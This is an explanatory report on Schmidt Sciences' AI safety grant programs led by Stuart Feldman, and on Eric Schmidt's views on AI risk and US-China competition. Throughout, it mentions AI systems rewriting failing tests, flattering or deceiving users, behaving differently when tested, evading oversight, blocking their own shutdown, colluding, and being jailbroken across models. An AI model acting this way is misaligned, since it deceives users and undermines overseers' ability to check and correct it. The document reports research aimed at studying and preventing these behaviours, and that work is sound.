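# Stuart Feldman and Eric Schmidt's Philanthropy in AI Safety and Governance

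## Stuart Feldman's role in the Schmidts' philanthropy

Stuart Feldman is an American computer scientist and the president and chief scientist of Schmidt Sciences, the nonprofit through which Eric and Wendy Schmidt fund science. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wendy Schmidt is a philanthropist and investor who has built nonprofits for close to two decades. Schmidt Sciences funds telescopes, climate models, ocean research and work on artificial intelligence. Since February 2025 it has also made grants for AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm. Eric Schmidt separately chairs the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a think tank he founded that focuses on US technological competition, above all with China.

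Frontier AI means the most capable general AI systems at a given time. Misalignment occurs when an AI system pursues something other than what its developers or users intend. For example, an AI agent whose user wants working code might rewrite the tests that the code fails. Schmidt Sciences' *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026) compares frontier AI development to alchemy, arguing that nobody yet has a scientific understanding of what makes such systems trustworthy.

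### From Bell Labs to Schmidt Sciences

Feldman studied astrophysics at Princeton and took a doctorate in applied mathematics at MIT. At Bell Labs, AT&T's research laboratory, he belonged to the original group that created the Unix operating system. There he also wrote Make, the program most programmers still know him for. Large programs consist of many files, and changing one usually means rebuilding others that depend on it. A programmer lists these dependencies once, and Make then checks which files have changed and rebuilds only what is out of date. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society for computer scientists, gave Feldman its Software System Award for Make in 2003.

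He went on to Bellcore, IBM and Google, rising to vice president, and served as president of the ACM from 2006 to 2008. His career was in software tools and then in research management. He now oversees grants in machine learning and AI safety, neither of which was his specialty.

The Schmidts founded Schmidt Futures, a philanthropic venture, in 2017, and Feldman was its chief scientist by January 2020. In August 2023 the chief executive, Eric Braverman, left to start his own charity. Axios' *First look* (2023) reported that Feldman and Elizabeth Young McNally, who ran the organization's talent ventures, would take over as co-CEOs. The Schmidts launched Schmidt Sciences in January 2024. In their launch statement, the couple described it as a new charity that had grown out of the science work at Schmidt Futures, and named Feldman to lead it. His staff biography, Schmidt Sciences' *Stuart Feldman*,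 still gave his title as president on 23 November 2026.

### How the Schmidts organize their giving

The Eric and Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation, the parent organization, is a private foundation, meaning a charity funded by one family rather than by public donations. Its subsidiaries include Schmidt Sciences, LLC, according to Schmidt Sciences' *FAQs*, and the company that now operates Schmidt Futures, according to Schmidt Futures' *Frequently asked questions*. SCSP also began under the Fund. SCSP's *Dr. Eric Schmidt announces Special Competitive Studies Project* (2021) gives its parent as the "Schmidt Innovation Fund", presumably the same foundation under a shorter name, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Eric & Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation* reported at the time that Eric Schmidt was committing his own money to SCSP.

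Schmidt Sciences funds research through five centers: AI and advanced computing, astrophysics and space, biosciences, climate, and science systems. Schmidt Futures gave up the science programs and now supports projects that bring together talented people and technology to work on specific, finite problems. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) makes policy recommendations. Feldman was not part of its leadership at launch, which consisted of Eric Schmidt, former defense and security officials, and a former chairman of the House Armed Services Committee.

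Schmidt Futures says that its past activities drew on "diverse types of charitable and non-charitable capital", so the money it provided in its early years did not necessarily take the form of grants.

Eric Schmidt's business interests are legally separate from his philanthropy. His May 2023 disclosure to a House committee, *Witness Disclosure Requirement* (Schmidt, 2023), lists companies that he served as a director, officer or adviser, including Hillspire, the family's investment office; SandboxAQ, which works on AI and quantum technology; and Rebellion Defense, which makes military software. It separately lists the charities on whose boards he sat, including SCSP and the Fund for Strategic Innovation. Still, as of 2023 he was a director of the foundation that now owns Schmidt Sciences, the chair of the think tank, and a director, officer or adviser of companies with AI products to sell.

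The Fund's total giving is harder to determine. Granted AI, a commercial site for grant seekers, puts it at $37 million in 2020 and $244.1 million in 2024. These are a vendor's figures rather than a set of accounts, and they don't show how much went to AI.

### Who sets the priorities

Feldman runs the programs, but who chooses their topics is less clear and probably varies by program.

Descriptions of Feldman's duties suggest he has a good deal of influence. Schmidt Sciences says he is responsible for creating fellowships, supporting new research projects and driving larger ones. CITRIS's *Stuart Feldman*, a biography from a University of California technology institute, says he advises on scientific activities, arranges grants and plans new programs. Yet AP News' *Philanthropist Wendy Schmidt insists science and immersive media can inspire action* (2025) describes the couple's philanthropies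 as a whole as "led by Wendy Schmidt".

Eric Schmidt's own influence is easier to see in the AI work. AI2050 is the Schmidts' fellowship for researchers working toward an AI that has benefited society by 2050. When Schmidt Futures announced it in February 2022, it credited Schmidt and James Manyika with conceiving the program and named them co-chairs. Its account of the program's origin does not mention Feldman. The co-chairs also shaped the program's agenda. AI2050's *Working List of Hard Problems in AI* draws on research and initiatives they had taken part in, and on conversations with outside experts.

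Manyika had been an unpaid adviser to Schmidt Futures since 2019. By late 2025, he was a senior vice president at Google and still co-chair of AI2050, according to The American Bazaar. One of the program's two leaders is therefore a senior executive at a frontier AI developer. Schmidt Futures says that Google and its parent Alphabet play no role in its own work, and nothing suggests that either company directs AI2050.

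Schmidt Sciences applies its rules on university overheads to any funding it "recommends from any source", which hints that its staff recommend at least some grants and someone else approves them. These accounts don't show who gives that approval, how large a budget Feldman controls, or whether Eric Schmidt reviews individual AI awards before they are made, so it would be a mistake to treat any single grant as either man's personal choice.

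### Feldman's own account of the work

The most detailed statement in Feldman's own name is *Schmidt Futures* (Feldman, 2020), an early set of slides that he showed on 15 January 2020 to a National Academies board concerned with research data. The slides presented Schmidt Futures as "a risk transfer strategy to create public value from private philanthropy". The idea is that a donor can afford to lose money on a project that fails, and so can go first where others hesitate. Schmidt Futures' *Fact Sheet for Partners* (2022) later described the strategy in terms of risk that governments and businesses can't take alone.

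In practice, Feldman told the board, this meant backing talented people with "limited track records" and building each program on a thesis about what was holding research back. One thesis was that scientists avoid really new work because it is risky, so Schmidt Futures had made more than 20 seed grants for unproven projects. Another was that universities had to change before they could make good use of software and AI, and five of them were trying different approaches with Schmidt money. A third was that shared resources, such as very large data storage, could have a huge effect, a view that perhaps reflects Feldman's experience creating the software tool Make.

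The slides presented AI as a research tool. Six projects used it to drive what Feldman called the "outer loop" of research, roughly the cycle of deciding what to try next, in fields including antibiotics, catalysts and climate models. The list of programs did not include AI safety.

Feldman's published remarks on Schmidt Sciences' trustworthy AI work are brief. In a signed letter in the foundation's *2025 Impact Report*, he listed "implementing a Science of Trustworthy AI program" among its milestones, along with a new system of observatories, but did not elaborate. Most of the letter concerns the pressures on science and the researchers the foundation supports. In a separate letter, founders Eric and Wendy Schmidt gave "to pursue AI for good" as one of their reasons for starting Schmidt Sciences.

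A second Schmidt Sciences slide deck in the National Academies' files, dated 19 November 2025, is by Feldman's colleague Suhas Mahesh, though it is easy to mistake for Feldman's own. In *Braver, Newer Science*, Mahesh (2025) asked how philanthropy should reassess its risks and opportunities now that enormous sums of private capital are flowing in, and how to prevent "private capture" of new AI tools for science. If the case for philanthropy is that nobody else will take the risk, as argued in 2020, this private money weakens the case in some areas, and donors have to look for work that companies still aren't doing. It is not known whether Feldman would put it that way.

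Feldman's most recent public appearance was at Oxford's Sheldonian Theatre on 17 June 2026, where he gave "Steering the Disruption", a lecture on how AI is changing science and what philanthropy can do about it. University of Oxford's *Oxford Schmidt AI in Science Annual Lecture 2026* (2026) promised a recording afterwards, but a search has found only announcements, so this account relies on the abstract. It described a "dual challenge" of using AI to speed up real discovery while preserving the rigor that gives science its credibility. The abstract mentions "destabilising effects" on scientific research, but not misalignment or the dangers of frontier AI. Schmidt Sciences funds both the lecture series and the Oxford program that hosts it, so a focus on AI in science is expected, and the omission is weak evidence about Feldman's views on anything else.

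### AI giving before the safety grants

The Schmidts had two large AI programs running before they funded AI safety under that name. The first was AI2050, with a pledge of $125 million over five years. Its founders ask researchers to imagine that it is 2050 and AI has been hugely beneficial, and then to work out which problems people must have solved. The list covers opportunities as well as risks, and AI2050 expects to keep revising it. A problem also counts as solved if researchers make enough progress to stay well ahead of it as AI advances.

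The first five fellows came from a range of fields. They included the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, the legal philosopher John Tasioulas, and Stuart Russell of Berkeley, who proposed to make AI more interpretable and provably safe through probabilistic programming. Eric Schmidt's emphasis has shifted somewhat. In Schmidt Futures' launch announcement, he spoke of preparing for "unintended consequences" and pointed to social media's effect on elections. When the 2025 fellows were named, he said in The American Bazaar that AI was "underhyped", especially in its potential to benefit humanity.

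Researchers cannot apply for AI2050 fellowships. AI2050's *Fellows Community* describes a closed nomination process for early career fellows, and AI2050 chooses senior fellows the same way. This is slightly at odds with the aim of finding people who lack a track record, since a nominator must already know of them, although the early career awards do go to postdocs and faculty without tenure. AI2050 generally makes about 15 early career awards a year, sometimes more. Schmidt Sciences offered each early career fellow in the 2023 group up to $300,000 over two years, and the projects now run for three.

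By November 2025 the program had 99 fellows. Schmidt Sciences' *News and Updates* lists another 28 on 1 October 2026. According to ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers, six of these are senior fellows and 22 are early career fellows. Several of the new fellows' projects could be considered safety research. Francis Bach, of the French institute Inria, plans an external auditing layer that tests whether the evidence justifies an AI system's action or whether the system should defer. Sahar Abdelnabi, in Tübingen, will study what happens when AI agents trust one another too much. But Bernhard Schölkopf's project, which aims to build systems that learn cause and effect by acting and experimenting, would mainly advance what AI can do.

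The five-year, $125 million pledge, which runs until early 2027, is difficult to match against the awards. Schmidt Sciences announced up to $5.5 million for the early career fellows of 2023, $12 million for the 2024 cohort and $18 million for 2025, or $35.5 million in all. That total excludes the earliest senior fellows and the 2026 cohort, and the pledge may cover more than fellowships, so the gap doesn't show that the money has gone unspent.

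The second program, the Eric and Wendy Schmidt AI in Science Postdoctoral Fellowship, is larger and has little to do with safety. The $148 million initiative teaches young scientists and engineers to use AI in their own fields. UC San Diego said when it joined that the program would support about 160 postdocs a year at nine universities in the United States, Canada, Britain and Singapore, and that San Diego would choose a new group each year for six years. Feldman, then still chief scientist of Schmidt Futures, predicted "an immediate acceleration of AI applications across several disciplines". There is no comparable public record of his enthusiasm for safety research.

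The AI safety program started much smaller, with $10 million in February 2025.

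## AI safety grants under Feldman, 2025 to 2026

### The first cohort

The initial $10 million went to 27 projects, an average of about $370,000 each. According to Schmidt Sciences' *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025), the researchers would develop technical methods for testing large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to make them less prone to harm, error and misuse. Grantees also received computing power from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and access to OpenAI's models, which university researchers often can't afford.

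The grantees hold different views of AI. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, is among the best-known scientists warning that advanced AI could be catastrophic. Arvind Narayanan of Princeton co-wrote *AI Snake Oil*, a book about exaggerated claims for AI. Zico Kolter heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon and sits on OpenAI's board. People who disagree about whether AI threatens humanity can still want better tests of it, so funding these researchers doesn't commit Schmidt Sciences to any one view of the danger.

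Michael Belinsky, who then led the program, justified it mainly by a lack of funding for the field. He called AI safety a new field "underfunded by philanthropy, commercial AI labs, and the government". The announcement also mentioned weak safety benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) and academics' lack of resources.

Feldman said it was essential to address "these gaps" now. He called the program "a movement to energize the scientific community into action" and said that a foundation of safety science would ensure that AI systems serve humanity "responsibly and equitably". His tone was much warmer than in the foundation's later impact report, where he gave the program a single line. These are ambitious goals for 27 research grants, though such claims are common in press releases. Feldman did not indicate in the statement whether he worries most about losing control of very capable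 systems or about the everyday mistakes and unfairness of existing ones.

Schmidt Sciences' *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* gives a fuller argument for philanthropic funding of AI safety research. AI companies do most of the safety research on the largest models, but they have less reason to pay for basic safety science than for better products, especially when the benefits are spread widely or take years to arrive. Schmidt Sciences therefore treats this research as a global public good and funds it at universities and nonprofits. Feldman made a similar case in 2020, arguing that donors should fund work that others hesitate to fund.

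However, the grantees were not fully independent of the companies. They relied on OpenAI for access to its models, and one of OpenAI's board members held a grant. There is no evidence that these ties affected the selection of grantees or their research, but a program meant to build expertise outside the companies still needed their cooperation.

### What the grants paid for

Kolter's project illustrates what the program meant by fundamental science. Developers train chatbots to refuse dangerous requests, and an adversarial attack is an input designed to defeat that training. In 2023, Kolter's research showed how to get around the guardrails of ChatGPT, Claude and Google Bard, which came from three different companies. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Kolter Joins New $10M AI Safety Science Program*, the new grant is for studying why an attack developed for one model also works on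 others, which researchers call adversarial transfer.

Transfer makes attacks much easier. An attacker can download a free model, experiment on it as long as necessary, and then use the finished attack on a commercial model whose inner workings are secret. The right defense depends on why attacks transfer. If models share weaknesses because companies train them on much the same text, a company that patches its own model does little to protect other companies' models, and the next model trained on that text may have the same weakness. If the cause is instead a common method of safety training, developers could change the method. A benchmark can measure how often attacks transfer, but it can't identify which cause is responsible.

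Adams (2025) reported in *CS professors Daniel Kang and Bo Li join Schmidt Sciences AI Safety* that two other grants went to the University of Illinois. Kang set out to measure how well AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, can perform complex cyberattacks. Li planned a virtual environment in which algorithms automatically attack AI systems to find their weaknesses. Li also wanted to know how much access to a model an evaluator needs for different levels of testing, which matters to outside bodies that must judge a company's product. Both universities announced the grants as the work was starting, so they had no findings yet, and neither gave the amounts.

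Other universities have published the amounts of their grants. At Ohio State, Huan Sun, Yu Su and Zhiqiang Lin received $500,000 for AI safety research, according to *Event Recap* (2026) from the university's data analytics institute, TDAI. Their colleague Sachin Kumar received $92,364 to study LLM safety at inference time, the subject of the program's second call.

### Reasoning models and the Alignment Project

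The second call opened on 13 March 2025, a month after the launch. It concerned reasoning models, which do extra computation while answering (at "inference time") and typically write out intermediate steps before the final answer. Schmidt Sciences' *Safety in the Inference-Time Compute Paradigm* (2025) offered up to $500,000 for projects of 12 to 18 months. Applicants had 500 words to name the most critical safety challenge or opportunity these models had created and explain how they would address it.

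One suggested topic was whether a model's written reasoning is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model reached its answer. A person or another program can read faithful reasoning and catch a bad plan before the model acts, but reasoning that isn't faithful may give false reassurance. Vasilis Syrgkanis of Stanford and Andrew Ilyas of Carnegie Mellon won a grant to improve models' explanations of how they reach their answers, according to Stanford MS&E's *Vasilis Syrgkanis receives Schmidt Sciences Science of Trustworthy AI award*.

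Atlas Wang's team at the University of Texas is working on a related problem. A model trained to leave sensitive information out of its answers may still include it in its reasoning. UT Austin's *Wang Receives Science of Trustworthy AI Grant* describes a plan to remove it from both. Tech Policy Lab's *Co-Director receives Schmidt Sciences award* (2026) reports that Aylin Caliskan at the University of Washington received $300,000 to study when and why LLMs engage in motivated reasoning, the human habit of arguing toward a conclusion one already favors.

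Schmidt Sciences lists 20 projects on inference-time computing. If each had received the maximum of $500,000, the total would have been $10 million, the same as for the first cohort. The awards to Kumar and Caliskan were well below the maximum, so the real total is probably lower.

On 30 July 2025 the foundation joined the Alignment Project, an international fund led by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI. Other members included Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and Canada's AI safety institute. Schmidt Sciences (2025) said the coalition planned to direct up to $20 million to research, including up to $1.3 million per project. The announcement gave no figure for Schmidt Sciences' own contribution, so the $20 million can't be added to the foundation's total. Mark Greaves, then executive director of the foundation's AI and advanced computing work, spoke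 for it and called alignment with human values "the great scientific challenge of our time". Bengio and Kolter, both grantees of the AI safety program, sat on the project's advisory board.

The first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. UK AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, fewer than one in 13 of those submitted, including projects outside computer science in fields such as economics and cognitive science. The low success rate gives some support to Belinsky's claim that the field was short of funds, although the number of applications doesn't show how many were worth funding. The shortlist is better evidence, since 41 proposals passed a first assessment but were not funded.

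### The 2026 research agenda

By March 2026 the program had a new name, Science of Trustworthy AI, and a much longer research agenda. Schmidt Sciences posted the agenda on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers. It begins by observing that misalignment already shows up in products, for example in models that flatter their users, deceive them, or find loopholes in the tasks they are given. It attributes this to two causes that often combine. Developers may train a model on an objective that doesn't capture what they want. Or many different behaviors may satisfy the objective, and the model learns one that nobody intended.

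Much of this work refers to a model's "goals". Schmidt Sciences uses the word for whatever a system reliably steers toward across situations, without assuming that the system does anything like planning. Simple rules of thumb could produce the same behavior, and one of the stated scientific objectives is to find out when "goal" is a useful description. This makes it easier for researchers who dislike the vocabulary of AI risk to apply.

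One of the agenda's three aims is to characterize and forecast misalignment. A model can pass every test during training because it has learned a stand-in for what its developers want, such as winning the user's approval instead of being helpful. The two goals lead to the same behavior until a user would rather hear something false. A sample question is which signals visible before a model's release best predict how it will misbehave afterward.

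The next aim is to develop measurements and remedies that still work in new situations. A good safety test should measure the property it is supposed to measure (construct validity), and its results should predict what the model does in real use (predictive validity). Many tests lack predictive validity because developers can train models to pass them. Models can also behave differently when they detect a test, and Schmidt Sciences asks how a measurement can stay informative when that happens. It also wants remedies that change what a model has learned, since much current training may change only the model's outputs.

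The remaining aim covers situations in which a human can't simply check an AI system's work, either because the system is more capable than its supervisors or because many systems interact and no single observer can follow what they are doing together. A sample question is when weaker supervisors can train stronger systems, and at what point this stops working. Most research on the problem has been theoretical, but the foundation thinks models are now capable enough for useful experiments. It warns that oversight methods can teach models to evade them, citing work by Chris Cundy and Adam Gleave. Schmidt Sciences' *Awardees* lists Cundy among the program's grantees.

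In 2025, Schmidt Sciences sought methods for testing and evaluating language models, and its spring call excluded broad alignment theory unless it dealt with inference-time computing. By 2026, its first priority had become explaining why models go wrong and predicting when they will. It warned applicants that proposals for new benchmarks or tools usually fail without a credible argument that they measure something real.

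One likely reason for the change is the speed of AI development. The spring 2025 call listed OpenAI's o1 and o3, DeepSeek's R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the new reasoning models, and none is near the frontier now. An explanation of how models generalize might remain useful longer than a test built around a particular model, which becomes outdated when the model does. The program's stated goals include approaches that are "resistant to obsolescence".

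The 2026 agenda still overlaps with the 2025 grants. The first cohort already included work on the causes of failures, such as Kolter's, and several projects on systems of interacting agents. It also included a guardrail meant as a step toward a "Cautious Scientist AI". That project is presumably Bengio's, since he uses the name Scientist AI for a system that would explain the world without acting in it. Testing remains a large part of the 2026 agenda.

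The program has funded technical research throughout. The spring 2025 call excluded "policy, regulatory, and governance frameworks", and the 2026 call is also for technical work. Some of the questions in the 2026 call would still interest regulators, such as what evidence should be enough to rely on a lie detector for AI models when deciding whether to release a model.

### The 2026 calls

The main 2026 call, which closed on 17 May, offered far larger grants than before. Applicants could request up to $1 million, or $1 million to $5 million or more, over one to three years. Two grants of $5 million would equal the first cohort's total funding. Schmidt Sciences said it was most interested in ambitious projects at the higher level and would favor those that were a main focus for their lead researchers. It also offered its own computing resources, software engineers, and credits for using frontier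 companies' models, and it preferred teams drawn from several laboratories. These terms suit established groups that can set aside time from other work. A young researcher with an unusual idea would fit better at the lower level or with a small grant like Kumar's.

A second call, a pilot program in interpretability, closed on 26 May. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside an AI model as it produces an answer. UC Santa Cruz's *Open call* (2026) gives the funding range as $300,000 to $1 million and the subject as deceptive behavior, defined as a contradiction between what a model says or does and what it internally represents as true or best. Under this definition, a model is deceptive if it tells a user that two medicines are safe together while internally representing the danger, but not if it simply has the facts wrong. Only a method that looks inside the model can tell these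 cases apart.

Researchers could propose ways to detect such contradictions, to steer models toward truthful answers, or to apply either technique in practice. All three depend on reading what a model "represents to be true", which is an unsolved research problem.

On 11 June Schmidt Sciences and four partners announced a call for research on the safety of many interacting agents. The partners were Google DeepMind, the Cooperative AI Foundation, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) and Google.org, Google's charitable arm. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) gives the total from all the funders as up to $10 million. Schmidt Sciences runs the call, but its share of the funding is not public. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety* lists grants of up to $300,000, or of $300,000 to $1 million, for one to two years.

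The concern is that agents that are safe individually may not be safe together. For example, if several retailers each use an AI agent to set prices, the agents could learn as a group to keep prices high without being told to, even if each one follows its owner's instructions. The call drew on three papers by the partners. Google DeepMind's paper considers the possibility that very capable AI will emerge from a network of specialized agents rather than one large model. ARIA's paper argues for infrastructure that would let agents make secure agreements without intermediaries. The Cooperative AI Foundation's paper describes failures that appear only in groups, including collusion and conflict.

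Tel Aviv University's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* lists the four areas open to applicants: test environments, the science of agent networks, infrastructure for agents, and oversight and control. The partners expect companies to solve some of the problems in these areas for commercial reasons and want to fund work on the ones that companies would leave unsolved.

By 1 November 2026 Schmidt Sciences had not announced any recipients from the three calls, according to Manifund, a grant platform that tracks AI safety funders. Decisions on the first two calls were due in the summer, and on the multi-agent call in the autumn. Successful applicants may have heard privately. The University of Washington didn't publicize Caliskan's 2025 award until April 2026, and because the award carries the program's new name, it is easy to mistake for a result of the 2026 calls. For now, the 2026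 figures are only amounts on offer, and the first two calls had no published total, so outsiders can't tell how much the program will spend.

Schmidt Sciences has also started some smaller efforts. In September 2026 it released GlossoGen, an open-source platform for studying the languages that AI agents develop among themselves, without announcing any new grants. The platform is meant to keep the agents' communication open to monitoring. Schmidt Sciences and David Bau of Northeastern University are also running an interpretability competition between attacking and defending teams.

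### Who runs the program

Feldman is responsible for the program as president, but others are closer to its scientific choices. Belinsky led the program at the start. Schmidt Sciences' *James Fox* lists Fox, a senior science associate, as its leader, and Peter Hase is also on the staff. Fox earned a doctorate in technical AI safety at Oxford, working on game theory, causality and reinforcement learning, then directed research at the London Initiative for Safe AI, a research center. The agenda's questions about causal reasoning and interacting agents are much closer to that background than to Feldman's career in software tools.

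Staff and outside reviewers assess the proposals. Manifund lists the advisory board's members as Greaves, Percy Liang, Yonadav Shavit, Ajeya Cotra and JueYan Zhang, who runs another AI safety fund. It estimates that only about two of the 11 people on the foundation's AI team work on safety. That is a small staff for three calls in one year, which may partly explain the delay.

The team has also lost its most senior safety specialist, Belinsky, who left in July 2026 for the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. Belinsky was by then directing the whole AI institute. As of 1 November, Schmidt Sciences' website named no successor, and its job advertisements mentioned a director without giving a name. Schmidt Sciences is recruiting up to three resident fellows for 2027, at $160,000 each, and its priority subjects include trustworthy AI and interpretability. Applications received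 by 15 December 2026 get priority.

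## Eric Schmidt's positions on AI risk and competition, and how the grants compare

Eric Schmidt has warned that AI systems could slip out of human control, which is a reason to slow development, and that the United States could lose its lead in AI to China, which is a reason to speed it up. He has tried to hold both views since 2017.

### From 2017 to the launch of the safety program

Schmidt's worry about China came first. At a Washington conference in November 2017, while he was still executive chairman of Google's parent company, he predicted that China would catch up with the United States in AI by 2020, overtake it by 2025 and dominate the industry by 2030. From 2018 to 2021 he led the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a temporary body that advised the federal government. In its final report, the commission warned that the United States was not prepared to defend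 itself or compete in the AI era. Schmidt and Ylli Bajraktari, a former Pentagon official, founded SCSP as an outgrowth of the commission. Goldman (2025), in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt’s AI Expo serves up visions of war*, describes Schmidt as the think tank's major funder.

In spring 2023 Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and others called for a six-month halt to work on the most complex AI systems. Schmidt opposed it because it would "simply benefit China", according to *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt doesn’t support a 6-month A.I. pause* (Prakash, 2023). But he said in the same interview that people might be understating the dangers, since language models, as they grow, develop behavior that nobody understands. He also worried about a "race to the bottom" in which companies release products without knowing what they are doing.

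He wanted the industry to agree on its own guardrails, because too few people in government understood the technology. That is a weak remedy for the race to the bottom he described, in which each company cuts corners because it expects its competitors to do the same. Voluntary guidelines do little to change that expectation.

By December 2024 Schmidt was telling ABC News that "government has a role". Confino (2024), in *Ex–Google CEO Eric Schmidt warns that when AI starts to self-improve*, quotes him as saying that once a system can improve itself, "we need to seriously think about unplugging it". He added that people must make sure the AI can't block its own shutdown. The pause he had rejected would have stopped a whole class of work at once, whereas unplugging applies to a particular system that crosses a threshold. It works only if somebody can tell when a system has crossed that threshold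 and has the authority to act.

Schmidt Sciences' February 2025 announcement of its AI safety program cited "a recent Wall Street Journal op-ed" by Schmidt on the need for safety protocols, without giving a title or date. Adams, who covered the launch for the University of Illinois, quoted a *Journal* article from 26 January 2024 in which Schmidt praised language models but wrote that it was still difficult "to encode human values". This may be the same op-ed, although it was a year old by then. In a statement for the launch, Schmidt said that advancing AI systems might act against human values and interests, but that "this risk is not inevitable", and he presented the program as one way to avoid it.

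### "Superintelligence Strategy"

In March 2025, Schmidt published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Dan Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which was already supplying computing power to the program's first grantees. The paper is the most developed attempt to reconcile Schmidt's worries about AI risk and competition.

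Superintelligence here means AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly every cognitive task. The argument is that if one country were about to build it, rival countries would have reason to stop the project whether or not they expected the system to stay under control. A country that alone possessed such a system might develop weapons that nobody else could match, or find a way around its rivals' nuclear deterrents, so a promise of peaceful use wouldn't reassure them. If it lost control of the system, other countries would be in danger too.

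Rival states also have the means to sabotage one another's AI projects. Frontier AI depends on fragile chip supply chains, laboratories with lax security, and huge data centers that give off too much heat to hide easily underground. A rival could covertly damage a training run, launch a cyberattack or, at the extreme, bomb the buildings. A government that knows this should hesitate before racing to build superintelligence. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. It recommends that governments make the standoff more stable by setting out how they would escalate, discussing where the limits lie, and eventually verifying what happens in one another's data centers.

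They most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without people. This is a form of recursive self-improvement, the threshold at which Schmidt had wanted someone ready to pull the plug. Under MAIM, a foreign government might be the one to shut the system down.

Deterrence would not stop terrorists, who have no data centers to threaten. So the second part of the strategy is nonproliferation: tracking advanced chips, protecting models from theft and building safeguards into them. The third part is competitiveness, which includes making more AI chips at home so that a crisis over Taiwan couldn't cut off the supply.

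Researchers at RAND, a think tank that does much of its work for the US government, have made the most serious published case against MAIM. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) responded directly to the MAIM paper in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, and Mazarr later restated and extended their objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. They argue that the threat isn't credible because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. They also argue that giving in to the threat would leave a country about as badly off as being attacked, since it would lose its AI program in both cases.

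Their gravest objection is that neither government could be sure how far the other had got, and there is no obvious point at which an attack becomes justified. Each would watch the other with near paranoia, and a mistake could start a war. The RAND authors warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr also argues that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War. Nuclear deterrence was stable because neither side could get away with striking first, whereas MAIM depends on both sides staying ready to do so. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) makes the narrower point that countries can't reliably observe each other's progress.

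Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja answered the critics in September 2025 in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, which Schmidt did not co-author. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) accept that poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs could cause a conflict, but they blame the race for superintelligence rather than their proposal. They argue that governments will be tempted to sabotage each other's projects anyway, and that an agreed framework would make this less likely to escalate. They also argue that even a rival determined to race would have to spend time and money protecting itself, which would slow it down.

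Hendrycks and Khoja think fully autonomous AI research can serve as the missing threshold, and that most projections allow months or years between that point and superintelligence. They add that deterrence can work without precise limits. For example, no country has taken down the US power grid with a cyberattack, even though the US government has never specified exactly which attacks would bring a nuclear response.

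The reply is convincing about where the danger comes from but weaker on the red line. Hendrycks and Khoja distinguish autonomous AI research from the AI-assisted research that companies already do. But a company could move from one to the other gradually, with people approving fewer and fewer steps, and a foreign intelligence service might see no change. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge from "a thousand incremental steps". If that is right, there may never be a clear moment to strike, or to threaten to. Mazarr's alternative is for both countries to promise not to attack each other's AI programs, gather better intelligence and harden their societies against AI-enabled attacks. This plan is less dangerous if it fails, though Mazarr concedes that the two countries don't trust each other enough for promises alone to work.

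### What Schmidt has said since

Schmidt has been inconsistent about how close recursive self-improvement is. At an SCSP event in April 2025 he said that computers were "now doing self-improvement" and "don't have to listen to us anymore", according to City AM's *Former Google CEO warns AI may soon ignore human control*. At Harvard on 1 December he said of self-improvement, "This is not true today," and predicted it within four years. By March 2026 he had spent a week reviewing the research, and he told an audience that self-improvement worked only in limited laboratory demonstrations. The later statements are more careful and probably a better guide to what he thinks.

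According to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Warns AI Could Think For Itself*, Schmidt also said in his Harvard talk that somebody would have to announce that AI had gone too far, but that people had not agreed "where that point is". His advice about unplugging AI therefore leaves open when to do it.

He has combined friendlier language about China with a strong wish to win. In his June 2025 keynote at SCSP's AI+ Expo for National Competitiveness in Washington, he described a scenario in which a rival is about six months behind the United States. Once AI progress became steep enough, he said, the rival could never catch up and would have to consider bombing American data centers. He also said that if he were building armed forces from scratch, AI-linked surveillance drones would send bomber drones to their targets, and that he wanted "a small amount of the government's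 money" to go to the companies that make these drones.

In a March 2026 appearance, Schmidt called China a "competitor" and "not enemy", and said he wanted the United States to do whatever it takes to win the AI race (transcript in Singju Post, 2026). He said he was "not suggesting slowing anything down", only shaping AI so that it didn't cross certain lines, such as harming children. When asked, he said he still believed his earlier remark that it might take a disaster on the scale of a modest Chernobyl for the world to take AI safety seriously. His example was a biological or nuclear attack that AI had helped to bring about, after which American and Chinese leaders would finally meet. He stressed that he was describing what might happen and did not want it to.

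In July 2026 Schmidt signed an economists' statement on AI (Sunil, 2026, *Nobel Prize winners, former Google CEO sound alarm on AI*). The more than 200 signatories included 16 Nobel laureates and Yoshua Bengio, one of the safety program's first grantees. The statement warned of a transformation larger and much faster than the Industrial Revolution, with large-scale job losses among the risks, and called for action now to prepare institutions. Because it concerned the economy, his signature is little evidence of his views on loss of control.

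News sites also circulated a blunter warning that September. In Dnevnik.ba's *Bivši šef Google* (2026), a Croatian-language article that relies on the *Times of India*, Schmidt predicts that AI agents will develop a language people can't understand and says we should then unplug them. The article gives no date or occasion for the remarks, but they are probably old, because Schmidt made the same prediction and gave the same advice in a 2024 interview with *Noema* magazine. They shouldn't count as evidence that he became more alarmed in 2026.

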